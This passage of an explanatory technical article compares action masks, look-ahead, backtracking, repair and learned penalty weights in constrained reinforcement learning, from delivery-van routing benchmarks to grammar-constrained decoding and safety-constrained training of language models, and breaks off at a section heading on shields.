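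| One-step look-ahead | A, B, C | B | A | none | 1/3 |
| Two-step look-ahead | A, B | B | none | not reached | 1/2 |
| Exact | A | B | not reached | not reached | 1 |

With one-step look-ahead, a van that starts with A has to continue to B and then C, and it is on time. A van that starts with B has to continue to A, reaches C at time 6 and gets back to the depot one unit late. The two-step mask rules out starting with C but still allows starting with B, because that van is late only on its fourth trip. Three-step look-ahead would rule out B too, so for this van it is the same as the exact mask.

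These masks never forbid a trip that could lead to an on-time round, as long as a detour is never quicker than the direct trip. If the van can't reach B in time by driving straight there, it can't get there in time through another customer either. But if a motorway made it quicker to reach B through C, a look-ahead mask could forbid the only route that works.

Each further step requires much more computation. On a route with 100 customers, the one-step mask has to check about 333,000 pairs of stops, and the two-step mask has to check up to 24.5 million sequences of three.

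### Look-ahead combined with a penalty

Bi and colleagues (2024) proposed proactive infeasibility prevention (PIP), which combines one-step look-ahead with a Lagrangian penalty on total lateness and on the number of late stops. They keep the multiplier fixed, so they don't have to update it during training.

The delivery example shows how much a partial mask can help a penalty. One-step look-ahead removes A-C-B and B-C-A, the two late orders that save fuel. Every remaining order burns 7 units, so any penalty above zero makes A-B-C the best, whereas without a mask the penalty has to exceed 3. Learning is also easier, because the policy mainly has to learn where to start. The chance that a batch of eight random rounds contains no on-time round falls from 23% to 4%.

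Bi and colleagues tested PIP on 10,000 problems at each level of difficulty. To create a hard problem, they put the customers in a random order and set each time window around the arrival time in that order, so an on-time route always exists. The policy attempted each problem eight times, using rotated and mirrored copies of the map. A problem counted as unsolved if all eight attempts failed.

On hard problems with 100 customers, the penalty alone left every problem unsolved, while PIP left 16.27% unsolved. A second step of look-ahead reduced this to 12.88%, but the time for all 10,000 problems rose from 48 seconds to 35 minutes. On easy problems of the same size, the penalty alone solved every problem, and only about 2% of individual attempts failed.

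They also compared PIP with LKH3, a conventional routing solver. With its default settings, LKH3 solved all but 0.07% of the hard problems, but it took 1.4 days. With a limit of 0.9 seconds per problem, about as long as PIP takes when solving them one at a time, LKH3 left 97.28% unsolved. But on easy and medium problems, LKH3 found shorter routes than PIP even with this limit. The case for PIP is therefore strongest when the problem has tight deadlines and an answer is needed quickly.

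A policy trained with look-ahead also comes to depend on it. On medium problems with 50 customers, PIP left 0.90% of problems unsolved with its usual one step of look-ahead and 47.28% with none. A policy trained with the penalty alone left only 3.77% unsolved. Huang and Ontañón saw the same problem when they removed the mask in their strategy game.

### Predicting the mask

Look-ahead slows training in particular, because the program has to compute masks for a huge number of practice routes. PIP-D, a second version of the method, trains an additional part of the network to predict the look-ahead mask. The program computes real masks only during some periods of training, to keep the predictions up to date, and uses the predictions the rest of the time.

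On hard problems, the look-ahead mask can forbid 20 times as many trips as it allows. A predictor that labelled every trip as forbidden would be right 95% of the time but useless. To prevent this, Bi and colleagues weight each error by the total number of trips divided by twice the number in the same class (allowed or forbidden). At a ratio of 20 to 1, an error on an allowed trip counts 10.5 times and an error on a forbidden trip about 0.5 times. Without these weights, the predictor got every example of the rarer class wrong on some of the harder datasets, and the policy found no feasible routes.

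PIP-D left 6.48% of the hard 100-customer problems unsolved, compared with 16.27% for PIP. Learning to predict the mask may have helped the network learn something useful about deadlines, as the validity classifiers helped the largest network in Craftax. But on hard problems with 50 customers, PIP-D did slightly worse than PIP, leaving 3.07% unsolved compared with 2.67%.

Predicting the mask saves time in training, but the trained policy still needs the computed mask when it is used. In the tests, PIP-D took as long as PIP, and without any look-ahead it left 63.29% of the hard 100-customer problems unsolved.

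### Backing out of dead ends

A program that is only planning a route can undo a choice, unlike a van that has already driven to C. Li and colleagues use this in LMask. At each point of the route, the program uses a look-ahead mask to list the stops that might still work. If the list is empty, the program goes back one stop, crosses off the choice it made there and picks another.

Suppose LMask uses one-step look-ahead for the van and the policy makes the worst possible choices:

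1. At the depot, the list is A, B and C, and the policy picks C.
2. At C, the list is empty. The program goes back to the depot and crosses off C.
3. The policy picks B. The list there contains only A, so the van continues to A.
4. After B and A, only C is left, but the van would then be late at the depot, so the list is empty. The program goes back to B and crosses off A.
5. The list at B is now empty too. The program goes back to the depot and crosses off B.
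6. Only A is left at the depot. From there, the lists lead to B and then C, and the round is on time.

This takes three backtracks. A policy that picked at random would need 1.5 on average. If a simpler check tested only whether every remaining stop is still within reach, the worst case would be eight.

Li and colleagues prove that, with unlimited backtracking, the program always finds an on-time route if one exists. They also prove that every feasible route has a nonzero chance of being selected. This doesn't get around NP-hardness, because the program may need an enormous number of backtracks. In practice the program has a backtrack limit, and when it reaches that limit, it lifts the mask and finishes the route even if it will be late. With a limit of one, the program would use its only backtrack to leave C and then end up with B-A-C, which is one unit late. Training penalises this lateness.

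The weight of that penalty still matters. One set of hard problems had 50 stops and draft limits, where a freighter may be too heavily loaded to enter a shallow port. On these, a weight of 0.5 left 2.45% of problems unsolved and a weight of 1 left 0.04%. A weight of 2 left 0.01% but gave slightly longer routes. Raising the weight gradually from 0.5 to 2 left none unsolved and gave the shortest routes.

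When the program backtracks and returns the van to the depot, the van's location and the time are the same as before, so they don't show the network that the program has ruled out C. Li and colleagues therefore also tell the network how many choices the program has ruled out at the current point and whether the budget has run out. On medium problems with 50 customers, this shortened the routes and reduced the share of failed attempts from 0.14% to 0.05%.

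The table compares LMask with PIP and PIP-D in Li and colleagues' own tests on hard problems with 100 stops. The times are for the problems with time windows.

| Method | Unsolved, time windows | Unsolved, draft limits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 16.68% | 21.65% | 28 s |
| PIP-D | 6.60% | 8.43% | 31 s |
| LMask | 0.00% | 0.26% | 18 s |

LMask's routes were also shorter than those of the other two methods. On 128 hard problems with 500 customers, LMask solved all of them, taking about 16 seconds each. PyVRP, a strong conventional solver, had four minutes per problem and left 3.12% unsolved. PyVRP's routes were about 0.5% shorter where both succeeded.

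Backtracking seems to be a better use of computing time than deeper look-ahead. On the hard 100-customer problems, raising the backtrack limit by 100 added about two seconds to the total time, whereas one more step of look-ahead multiplied the time by about ten and helped only a little. But backtracking needs a good policy to guide it. Li and colleagues also tried it with two simple random rules, one that prefers nearby customers and one that prefers early deadlines, and neither solved any of the hard 100-customer problems with 64 attempts at each.

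### When an early mistake is expensive

The earlier a mistake happens, the more backtracking it can take to correct. Li and colleagues show this with two small draft-limit problems. In the first, the policy made its mistake at step 14 of the route, and a budget of 100 backtracks was enough to correct it. In the second, the mistake came at step 9 and left many possible continuations, all of which the program had to rule out before it could return to that step. It failed with a budget of 10,000 backtracks but succeeded with 11,000.

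For draft limits, though, this search is unnecessary. Li and colleagues make sure that their test problems have solutions by using a result from Rakke and three co-authors: if any order of the ports is feasible, the order from lowest draft limit to highest is too. The same test works partway through a voyage. To decide whether the freighter may go to a port next, the program can add that port's load, sort the remaining ports by draft limit and check whether the freighter could visit them in that order.

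This gives the exact mask and, for 100 ports, takes about 333,000 simple checks per route, the same as one-step look-ahead. It works because a port adds the same load whenever the freighter visits it. A van's travel time to a customer, however, depends on where the van is coming from, so visiting customers in order of deadline can fail even when another order works. It is therefore worth checking whether the exact mask really is too hard to compute before approximating it.

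### Repairing a finished route

Construct-and-Refine, which Bi and colleagues introduced in 2026, first builds a complete route, even if it runs late, and then improves it in 5 to 20 steps. In one version, each step cuts a few links in the route and reconnects the pieces. In another, each step takes out a stop and puts it back somewhere else.

For the van, moving one customer turns four of the five late routes into A-B-C. In A-C-B, for example, B moves ahead of C. Only C-B-A needs two moves. It can become A-C-B, which reduces its lateness from 2 to 1, and then A-B-C. A repair can change any part of the route directly, whereas backtracking has to undo everything after an early mistake to correct it.

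The program trains the two stages together. When a repair improves a route, the repaired version becomes an example for the stage that builds routes. That stage also gets a bonus for variety, so that repairs have different starting points. On hard problems with 50 customers, PIP alone left 2.67% unsolved, and adding a repair stage to a fixed PIP policy left 2.59%. Training both stages together left none unsolved.

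The next table gives the results for 10,000 hard problems with 100 customers.

| Method | Unsolved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 38.22% | 14 s |
| PIP | 6.96% | 32 s |
| Repair of random routes, 5,000 steps | 0.02% | 30 min |
| Construct-and-Refine without look-ahead, 20 steps | 2.34% | 2.1 min |
| Construct-and-Refine with look-ahead, 5 steps | 0.10% | 58 s |
| Construct-and-Refine with look-ahead, 20 steps | 0.02% | 2.4 min |

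Repair alone gets equally good results if it has enough time, so building a good route first mainly saves time. Look-ahead still helps a great deal, even though the program can repair its mistakes afterwards.

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the time windows here could be up to twice as wide. Bi and colleagues also tested Construct-and-Refine on the original, tighter problems without retraining it. It left 3.52% unsolved, compared with 31.37% for a PIP policy trained on wider windows and 4.62% for one trained on the tight ones. LMask solved all of its hard problems, which were similar to the tight ones, but it was trained on problems of that type. It therefore isn't clear which method is better.

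### Correct masks that are too strict

A mask that is easy to compute can still make the results worse. Bi and colleagues found this in a problem with a fleet of vehicles, where each route has a capacity, a maximum length, time windows and a mix of deliveries and pickups. A local mask is enough to guarantee a feasible solution here, because another vehicle can always take over, but with so many constraints the mask removes more than 60% of the stops.

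With this mask, a standard routing network produced routes 7.0% longer than those of OR-Tools, a conventional solver, on problems with 100 customers. When Bi and colleagues removed the mask and penalised violations instead, the routes were 1.6% shorter than those of OR-Tools. With 50 customers, the same change reduced the excess length from 9.2% to 2.3%. The masked network improved quickly at first but then levelled off at a worse solution than the slower-learning unmasked network eventually reached.

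The mask doesn't exclude the best solution, so the problem must lie in training. Bi and colleagues suggest that the mask leaves the policy too little room to explore. Doherty and colleagues' results with optical networks are consistent with this, since their transformer learned a good policy only when forbidden actions also contributed to the gradient. The problem disappears with a single simple constraint. When capacity was the only limit, the mask slightly reduced the routes' excess length, from 0.92% to 0.86%.

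Without the mask, 3.1% of Construct-and-Refine's solutions to the 100-customer problems broke a constraint before repair, and 1.9% still did afterwards. Although the mask was harmful during learning, the program switches it on for a final reconstruction, which removes the remaining violations and makes the routes slightly longer on average. The final routes were still 2.4% shorter than those of OR-Tools.

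### Learning an unknown mask by trial

So far, the designer has known the rule and lacked only the time to apply it. In the civil engineering tasks that Reboul and colleagues consider, the program has to discover which actions are allowed by trying them. They assume that each action in each state has *d* known features, written as a vector φ(*s*, *a*), and that the action is allowed if

φ(*s*, *a*) · *u* > 0

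where *u* is a list of *d* unknown weights. Trying an action reveals the exact value of this score. If the action is forbidden, the episode also ends, with no further reward.

Suppose a beam's score is *u*₁ times its thickness plus *u*₂ times its span. A beam of thickness 1 and span 4 scores −1, so it fails, and one of thickness 2 and span 4 scores 2, so it holds. Solving *u*₁ + 4*u*₂ = −1 and 2*u*₁ + 4*u*₂ = 2 gives *u*₁ = 3 and *u*₂ = −1. After a single failure, the program can calculate whether any beam will hold.

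In general, each trial either gives a new equation or has a result that the program could already have worked out. A program that never tries an action it knows to be forbidden therefore makes at most *d* mistakes. If an episode can earn at most H, these mistakes reduce the total reward by at most *d* × H. Reboul and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, because the loss must grow in proportion to both *d* and H.

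The bound depends heavily on the exact score. A simulation that returns only "pass" or "fail" shows whether the score is positive but doesn't give an equation. The features also have to carry over from one situation to another. If every action in every state has its own feature, *d* is the number of state-action pairs, and the program may have to try each one. The result also has to come immediately. If the van drives from A to C, the program gets no result for that trip until the van is late at B. The method therefore suits checks that are slow to run, but not checks that have to wait for the end of the episode.

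The order of the trials also matters. A common strategy, called optimism, is to act on the most favourable mask that fits everything the program has seen. If that mask is right, the program earns the best possible reward, and if not, it learns something. This strategy stays within the limit of *d* mistakes, but it can be wasteful.

In Reboul and colleagues' example, a program chooses among many doors in an episode that can earn up to H. One door earns the full H. Some of the others are forbidden and earn nothing, and the rest lead into a long corridor. The corridor ends at copies of the doors, and trying a copy reveals whether the original is allowed. By then the program has earned most of its reward, so it ends with at least H − 2.

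If H is 100, a program loses 100 units of reward by testing a forbidden door at the start, but at most 2 by testing its copy at the end of the corridor. An optimistic program never uses the corridor, because every untried door at the start might yield 100 and the corridor yields at most 99. If it has to rule out 20 forbidden doors, it loses 2,000 units instead of about 40.

An alternative, λ-planning, adds a bonus for reaching an action whose status is still unknown. Until the program reaches one, it uses only actions known to be allowed. It sets the bonus to the lowest value at which exploring looks as good as the most optimistic plan, so it runs its tests where they lose the least reward. In small random tasks, the two strategies performed about equally well when the program started with no information. λ-planning did better when the program already had the mask of a similar task, because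 it could then use actions that were certain to be allowed to reach tests that lost little reward.

### Masking some constraints and penalising others

PIP and LMask both mask the actions they can rule out in time and penalise any violations that remain. A designer can also use a mask for requirements that depend only on the current state and a penalty for those that depend on the whole run.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Material Handling*, did this for automated vehicles that carry materials around a simulated factory. New tasks arrive during the run, and vehicles sometimes break down. At each step, the program picks a vehicle and a rule for choosing its next task, such as taking the one due first. It must never assign a task to a vehicle that is busy or broken. The aim is to finish all tasks as early as possible while keeping the average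 delay per task below 50 time units.

The program can check at every step whether a vehicle is free, so it uses a mask to exclude busy vehicles. It can calculate the average delay only when all the tasks are finished, so it penalises the delay, using a multiplier that it adjusts during training.

An earlier method for this kind of problem had no mask. It picked the action with the highest estimated value and picked again if the vehicle for that action was unavailable. In Hu and colleagues' factory, the method repeated this forever, choosing the same unavailable vehicle each time because its estimates hadn't changed. With the mask, the program chose a valid action in about two milliseconds.

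The combined method kept the average delay within the limit in 75% of runs on the eight scenarios it had trained on, and in 74% on eight altered versions of them. Without a penalty, the same learning algorithm stayed within the limit in 62% of runs on both sets, and with a fixed penalty weight it did so in 58%. All the learning programs in the comparison used the mask, so the results show the benefit of the adjustable penalty but don't measure the mask's contribution.

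A simple rule that always takes the task with the earliest due date met the limit even more often on the training scenarios (86% of runs) and about as often on the altered ones (73%). But it usually took longer to finish all the tasks.

The limit of 50 applies to the expected delay. The combined method's average delay over 30 runs was below this limit in 14 of the 16 scenarios, although about a quarter of all individual runs exceeded it.

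## How does the same choice arise in training language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An episode is one complete response. If the model works as an agent, the episode is the whole run, and the actions include tool calls such as searching the web or sending an email.

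A program can check after every token whether the text can still become a valid database query, so developers tend to enforce formats by masking tokens that would break them. Whether a response is harmful usually depends on the finished text and the request it answers, so a person or another model judges it at the end, and developers tend to penalise harmful responses.

### What a token mask can enforce

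A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to enforce one. A parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next, and the program removes all the others before the model chooses.

This is an exact mask, because a token stays on the list only if some valid ending remains. Computing such a mask is NP-hard for the delivery van, but it usually takes little computation for a grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mask can be computed in polynomial time for any context-free grammar, the type that describes the syntax of most programming languages. For many of these grammars, the time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

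No parser can do this for harmfulness. Nearly every unfinished response can still be completed harmlessly, if only with a refusal, so an exact mask would allow almost every token until the response was about to reveal dangerous information. Finding that point would require a reliable judgment of the unfinished text at every step. A list of banned words is easier to apply but works badly. Banning "poison" would block first-aid advice about poisoning but allow dangerous instructions that use the chemical's name instead.

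Tool calls are easier to mask than words. The program that runs an agent can withhold the payment tool until the user has approved a purchase. But a series of permitted calls can still do harm, for example if the agent opens a private document and then emails it to the wrong person.

### How an exact mask distorts whole outputs

A token mask can enforce the grammar perfectly and still change the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives an example in which the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", it stops with probability 0.1. After "b", it writes "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. In all other cases its output is invalid.

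| Output | Probability without a mask | Share of valid outputs | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 93.75% | 60% |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 6.25% | 40% |

The third column shows the result of letting the model write freely and throwing away every invalid output. With the mask, the model starts with b 40% of the time, because b can still lead to a valid output, and must then continue with a. This makes "ba" more than six times as common as it should be.

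At each step, masking divides an output's probability by the allowed tokens' total probability under the model, which is 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the accumulated distortion a "projection tax", which can become large if the allowed tokens have low probability at many steps.

Park, Wang and colleagues (*Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, 2024) found the same effect in a working language model. They prompted it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used a mask to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. With the mask, the model's strings ended in 1 only 30% of the time, because whenever it started with 0, the mask forced it to complete the string as 00000.

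To preserve the model's preferences among valid outputs, the program should choose each token with a probability proportional to

P(token) × c(token)

where c is the probability that the model, writing freely after that token, would end up with a valid output. Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. A mask in effect replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. The exact value is impractical to compute because it depends on every possible continuation, so their method estimates it from repeated samples. After each sample, it lowers its estimates according to how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens along the way. The estimates converge to the right values, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this can take thousands of samples even to begin.

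Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do most of this work in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs freely, record the parser's state at every token, and train a small predictor of whether the output will be valid. Averaged over their grammars, the corrected probabilities were four to five times closer to the target than those from plain masking, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

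A van policy trained with an exact mask from the start doesn't have this problem, because it has no earlier preferences to preserve. A language model, however, has learned most of what it can do before anyone applies the mask. One remedy is to continue training with the mask in place, as Tuccio and colleagues do. In their illustration, a model would otherwise describe something as a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar allows neither word. It picks the next best word, "real", after which the grammar allows only "disaster". After training with the mask, it writes "major success" instead.

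Tuccio and colleagues train without labelled answers. A frozen copy of the original model scores each valid output on how probable it is given the input, and on how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training with only one of these scores sometimes gave worse results than no training, but combining them improved results by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks. They sample with the mask but compute the update from the unmasked probabilities, the shortcut that Huang and Ontañón tested in their strategy game. They do this deliberately, because the masked probabilities would not show how unlikely a forced token was without the mask.

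### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers have to judge harmfulness from finished responses. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. If people give one overall preference, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, a detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

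Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say that *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Their annotators agreed more often because they judged helpfulness and harm separately (69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference). One model predicted the reward and another predicted the cost, which was applied at the last token. Training then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, using a learned multiplier.

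Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, so the two can cancel, like the van's late and early arrivals. One response with a cost of 3 and three with a cost of −1 average zero, although a quarter of the responses are harmful. An adjustable margin can make the constraint stricter, but the budget still doesn't set the share of responses that may be harmful.

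After three rounds of training, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and evaluators also rated the model more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than the learned multiplier.

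*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the method to models that also take images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier, so the multiplier stays positive. Other successors change the constraint or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

### Why a penalty weight can vanish

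Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the program compares each response's reward with those of the others:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in a response gets the same advantage A. The update makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from a reference model.

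The obvious way to add a constraint is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and then standardise the result. Suppose a model writes four equally helpful responses, each with a reward of 1, and only the last is harmful, with a cost of 1. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. Their mean is 1 − λ/4, so the first three are λ/4 above it and the last is 3λ/4 below it. The standard deviation is 0.433λ. Standardising divides these differences by the standard deviation, and both are proportional to λ, so λ cancels.

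| λ | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 10 | 1, 1, 1, −9 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The harm therefore has its full effect at any positive weight λ, and no effect when λ is zero, because all four advantages are then zero. If harmful responses exceed the budget, the Lagrangian update keeps raising λ, but the higher value doesn't change how the model learns from this group.

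If the rewards also vary, λ does make a difference, but it doesn't simply scale the penalty. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0 and the costs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so that reward and cost are uncorrelated. Standardising then gives the reward an effective weight of 1/√(1 + λ²) and the cost an effective weight of λ/√(1 + λ²). At λ = 3 these are 0.32 and 0.95. Raising λ to 10 increases the cost's weight only to nearly 1.00 but cuts the reward's weight to 0.10, so the penalty hardly grows while the model learns less about being helpful.

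### Standardising reward and cost separately

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* by standardising the reward and the cost separately and then applying the weights. In the four-response example, the standardised cost is −0.58 for each harmless response and 1.73 for the harmful one. Each response's advantage is now −λ times its standardised cost, so the harmful response gets −0.17 at λ = 0.1 and −1.73 at λ = 1. In their program the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1, so raising one weight still lowers the others, but only by a known amount.

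Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective. Dividing by the group's standard deviation penalizes each violation more when violations are rare in the group. A single violation among four responses gets −1.73λ, while each of three violations gets only −0.58λ. If all four responses are violations, the cost has no effect, as in any batch without a feasible episode.

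The first test of the method used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. Each constraint allowed a violation rate of 1%. When the program combined reward and costs before standardising, the violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. This is the switch effect in the other direction, where a small weight acts like a large one. With separate standardising, the agent used the violations it was allowed, and the results varied less between runs.

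A harder test used a vision-language model that plans a car's path from camera images. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. Each scene gets an overall score from 0 to 1, which is zero if there is any violation.

| Training | On drivable area, real scenes | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
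| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constrained, combined before standardising | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained, standardised separately | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training directly on the overall score lowered that score. A plan with one small violation earns zero, the same as a plan with several serious ones, so the model gets little guidance on how to improve. The constrained methods helped, but none reached 99% for avoiding collisions or for staying on the drivable area. PPO with a multiplier did slightly better than the new method on synthetic scenes, but it needs a critic.

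The last experiment rewarded short answers to school mathematics problems and treated correctness as a constraint. With a 7-billion-parameter model, combining before standardising produced answers of about 120 tokens, and 73.1% of the answers were correct. Standardising separately produced longer answers, at about 257 tokens, and raised the share correct to 88.7%, so the weight on correctness had its intended effect only with separate standardising. PPO with a multiplier did about as well at this size (89.1% correct) but was clearly worse with the two smaller models.

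### Safety budgets for a vision-language model

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows the same cancellation in safety training, where it is complete. A scoring model estimates the probability *p* that a response gives real help with a harmful request. The reward for such a request is 1 − *p* and the cost is *p*, so the penalised reward is

1 − *p* − λ*p* = 1 − (1 + λ)*p*

Standardising within the group removes the factor 1 + λ every time, not only when the rewards happen to be equal.

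Han set two budgets, harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals of at most 10% of harmless ones. The second budget stops the model from meeting the first by refusing everything. With ordinary standardising, the multiplier for harm climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without improving the model. The resulting model gave harmful help on 10.2% of 1,037 held-out requests designed to provoke harmful answers, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO with no budget.

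The study's method keeps the multiplier in the advantage, either by standardising each objective separately or by not dividing by the standard deviation. It also corrects the scoring model's probabilities in the penalty and the multiplier update, because they greatly overstated how often the model refused. Standardising separately reduced harmful help to 7.6% on its own and to 4.8% with the correction. The corrected version that does not divide by the standard deviation reached 6.1%. These are averages over three training runs, and the 4.8% method beat standard GRPO in every run.

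The improvement carried over to attacks that hide the request in optimised images, where harmful help fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. The refusal rate on 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. This is within the budget, but 100 requests are too few for a precise estimate. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harmful help to 5.0% but made it refuse 25% of the same harmless requests.

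A separate experiment with another scoring model compared the budget with fixed weights. With a 10% budget, λ rose to about 2 and then settled at 1.42, and the trained model gave harmful help 7.6% of the time. Retraining with λ fixed at 1.42 gave a rate of 12.0%, about the same as with no budget, while fixing it at 2 gave 8.1%. The value a multiplier settles at may therefore be too low for a new run, because the higher values earlier in the original run contributed to the reduction in harmful help.

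The choice of training prompts also mattered. GRPO provides no training signal about harm when all the responses to a prompt are equally harmful, so Han looked for prompts that drew both harmful and harmless answers from the original model. Only 130 of 598 candidates did so in four attempts.

### Masking the workflow and penalising missed referrals

Some requirements on an agent's run are easy to check at each step, while others can only be checked once the agent makes its final decision. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with both kinds, built from the records of 2,428 visits to general practitioners. The model questions a simulated patient, asks for physical examinations and orders tests. It then either refers the patient to a specialist, which ends the episode, or makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment.

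A mask enforces the order of the workflow, so the model can't prescribe treatment before making a diagnosis. A rule like this can't determine which patients need a specialist, so the benchmark treats a missed referral as a cost, along with unnecessary referrals and the price of tests. Because the mask applies in both training and testing, the results don't show whether a model would follow the workflow without it.

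Chen and colleagues tested 16 models without further training and found that skill at diagnosis didn't make a model safe. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the required referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3%, but it also referred 71.8% of the patients it should have treated itself.

They then trained Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, using either ordinary GRPO or the constrained version from Girgis and colleagues. The test set had 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who didn't.

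| Training | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% (180 patients) | 21.1% (60 patients) |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% (168 patients) | 28.5% (81 patients) |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% (165 patients) | 26.1% (74 patients) |

Constrained training avoided 15 of the missed referrals but added 14 unnecessary ones. It did better than ordinary GRPO on both measures, but the difference in missed referrals was only three patients, too few to show that the constraint was responsible. The model still missed 82.1% of required referrals and, as Chen and colleagues stress, is far from safe to use.

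They don't test why the improvement was so small. One possible reason is that the original model seldom referred the patients who needed a specialist. If it refers such a patient in 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no referral, and in those groups the penalty for missing one cancels out. They also capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, which may have limited its effect.

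### Listing the allowed actions in the prompt

A language model can read instructions, which allows for a method between a mask and a penalty. In *VAM* ("verbalized action masking"), the prompt describes a chess position and lists the allowed moves. The model writes one move, and a program checks it against the list. The model has the allowed moves before it chooses, as it would with a mask, but it can still write a different move and has to learn from the fixed penalty for doing so.

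This method doesn't change the token probabilities, so it avoids the distortion that masking causes, and the policy that acts is the same as the policy that learns. However, it doesn't guarantee a legal move. It also requires a list short enough to fit in the prompt, which works for a chess position but not for the possible answers to an open question.

The program also uses the list to make the model try different moves during training. If every response in a group picks the same move, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from GRPO. The program therefore deletes the moves the model has just tried and prompts it again with the shorter list. It repeats this until the model picks the move a chess engine rates highest or the number of rounds reaches a limit. The shorter list leaves out some legal moves, and the model incurs the penalty if it repeats one of them.

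On 10,000 held-out puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. The method also improved the quality of moves in complete games. However, the GRPO models used the same type of prompt and the same checker, but their list was not shortened. The results therefore show the value of making the model try different moves, but not whether a list in the prompt works better than a token mask or a penalty without a list.

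## What does each method guarantee, and what if the checker is wrong?

Unlike a list of allowed moves in a prompt, penalties and masks come with guarantees, each under its own conditions.

| Method | During training | After training | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None | The best policy never violates the constraint | The penalty is large enough, and training finds the best policy |
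| Learned penalty weight | Violations average out to the budget over a long run | Average cost within the budget | The policy keeps up with the weight, and the designer mixes the saved policies or keeps updating the weight |
| Exact mask or shield | No violations | No violations while the mask or shield stays on | Its model of the world is right |

### Violations during training

With a penalty, the policy learns to keep the van on time from late arrivals during training. In a simulator, these failures waste only computing time, so a guarantee during training matters most when the policy learns in the real world.

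Yang and colleagues point out that a policy solves the constrained problem only once training converges, so the guarantee doesn't cover a policy whose training stopped earlier. In their emergency braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps drove into a state from which a violation was inevitable. After 10,000 steps, the policy stayed within the constraint.

The reward can level off while violations continue. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without protection learned to earn a reasonable reward in a grid with lava but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

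A learned weight does not guarantee that any particular episode will be safe. The van with a learned weight kept to its 10% budget over a long run, but a customer could not have known which rounds to avoid. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note that Lagrangian methods often work well but can't provably guarantee safety at any given time, and they use shields instead.

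### What a shield has to prove

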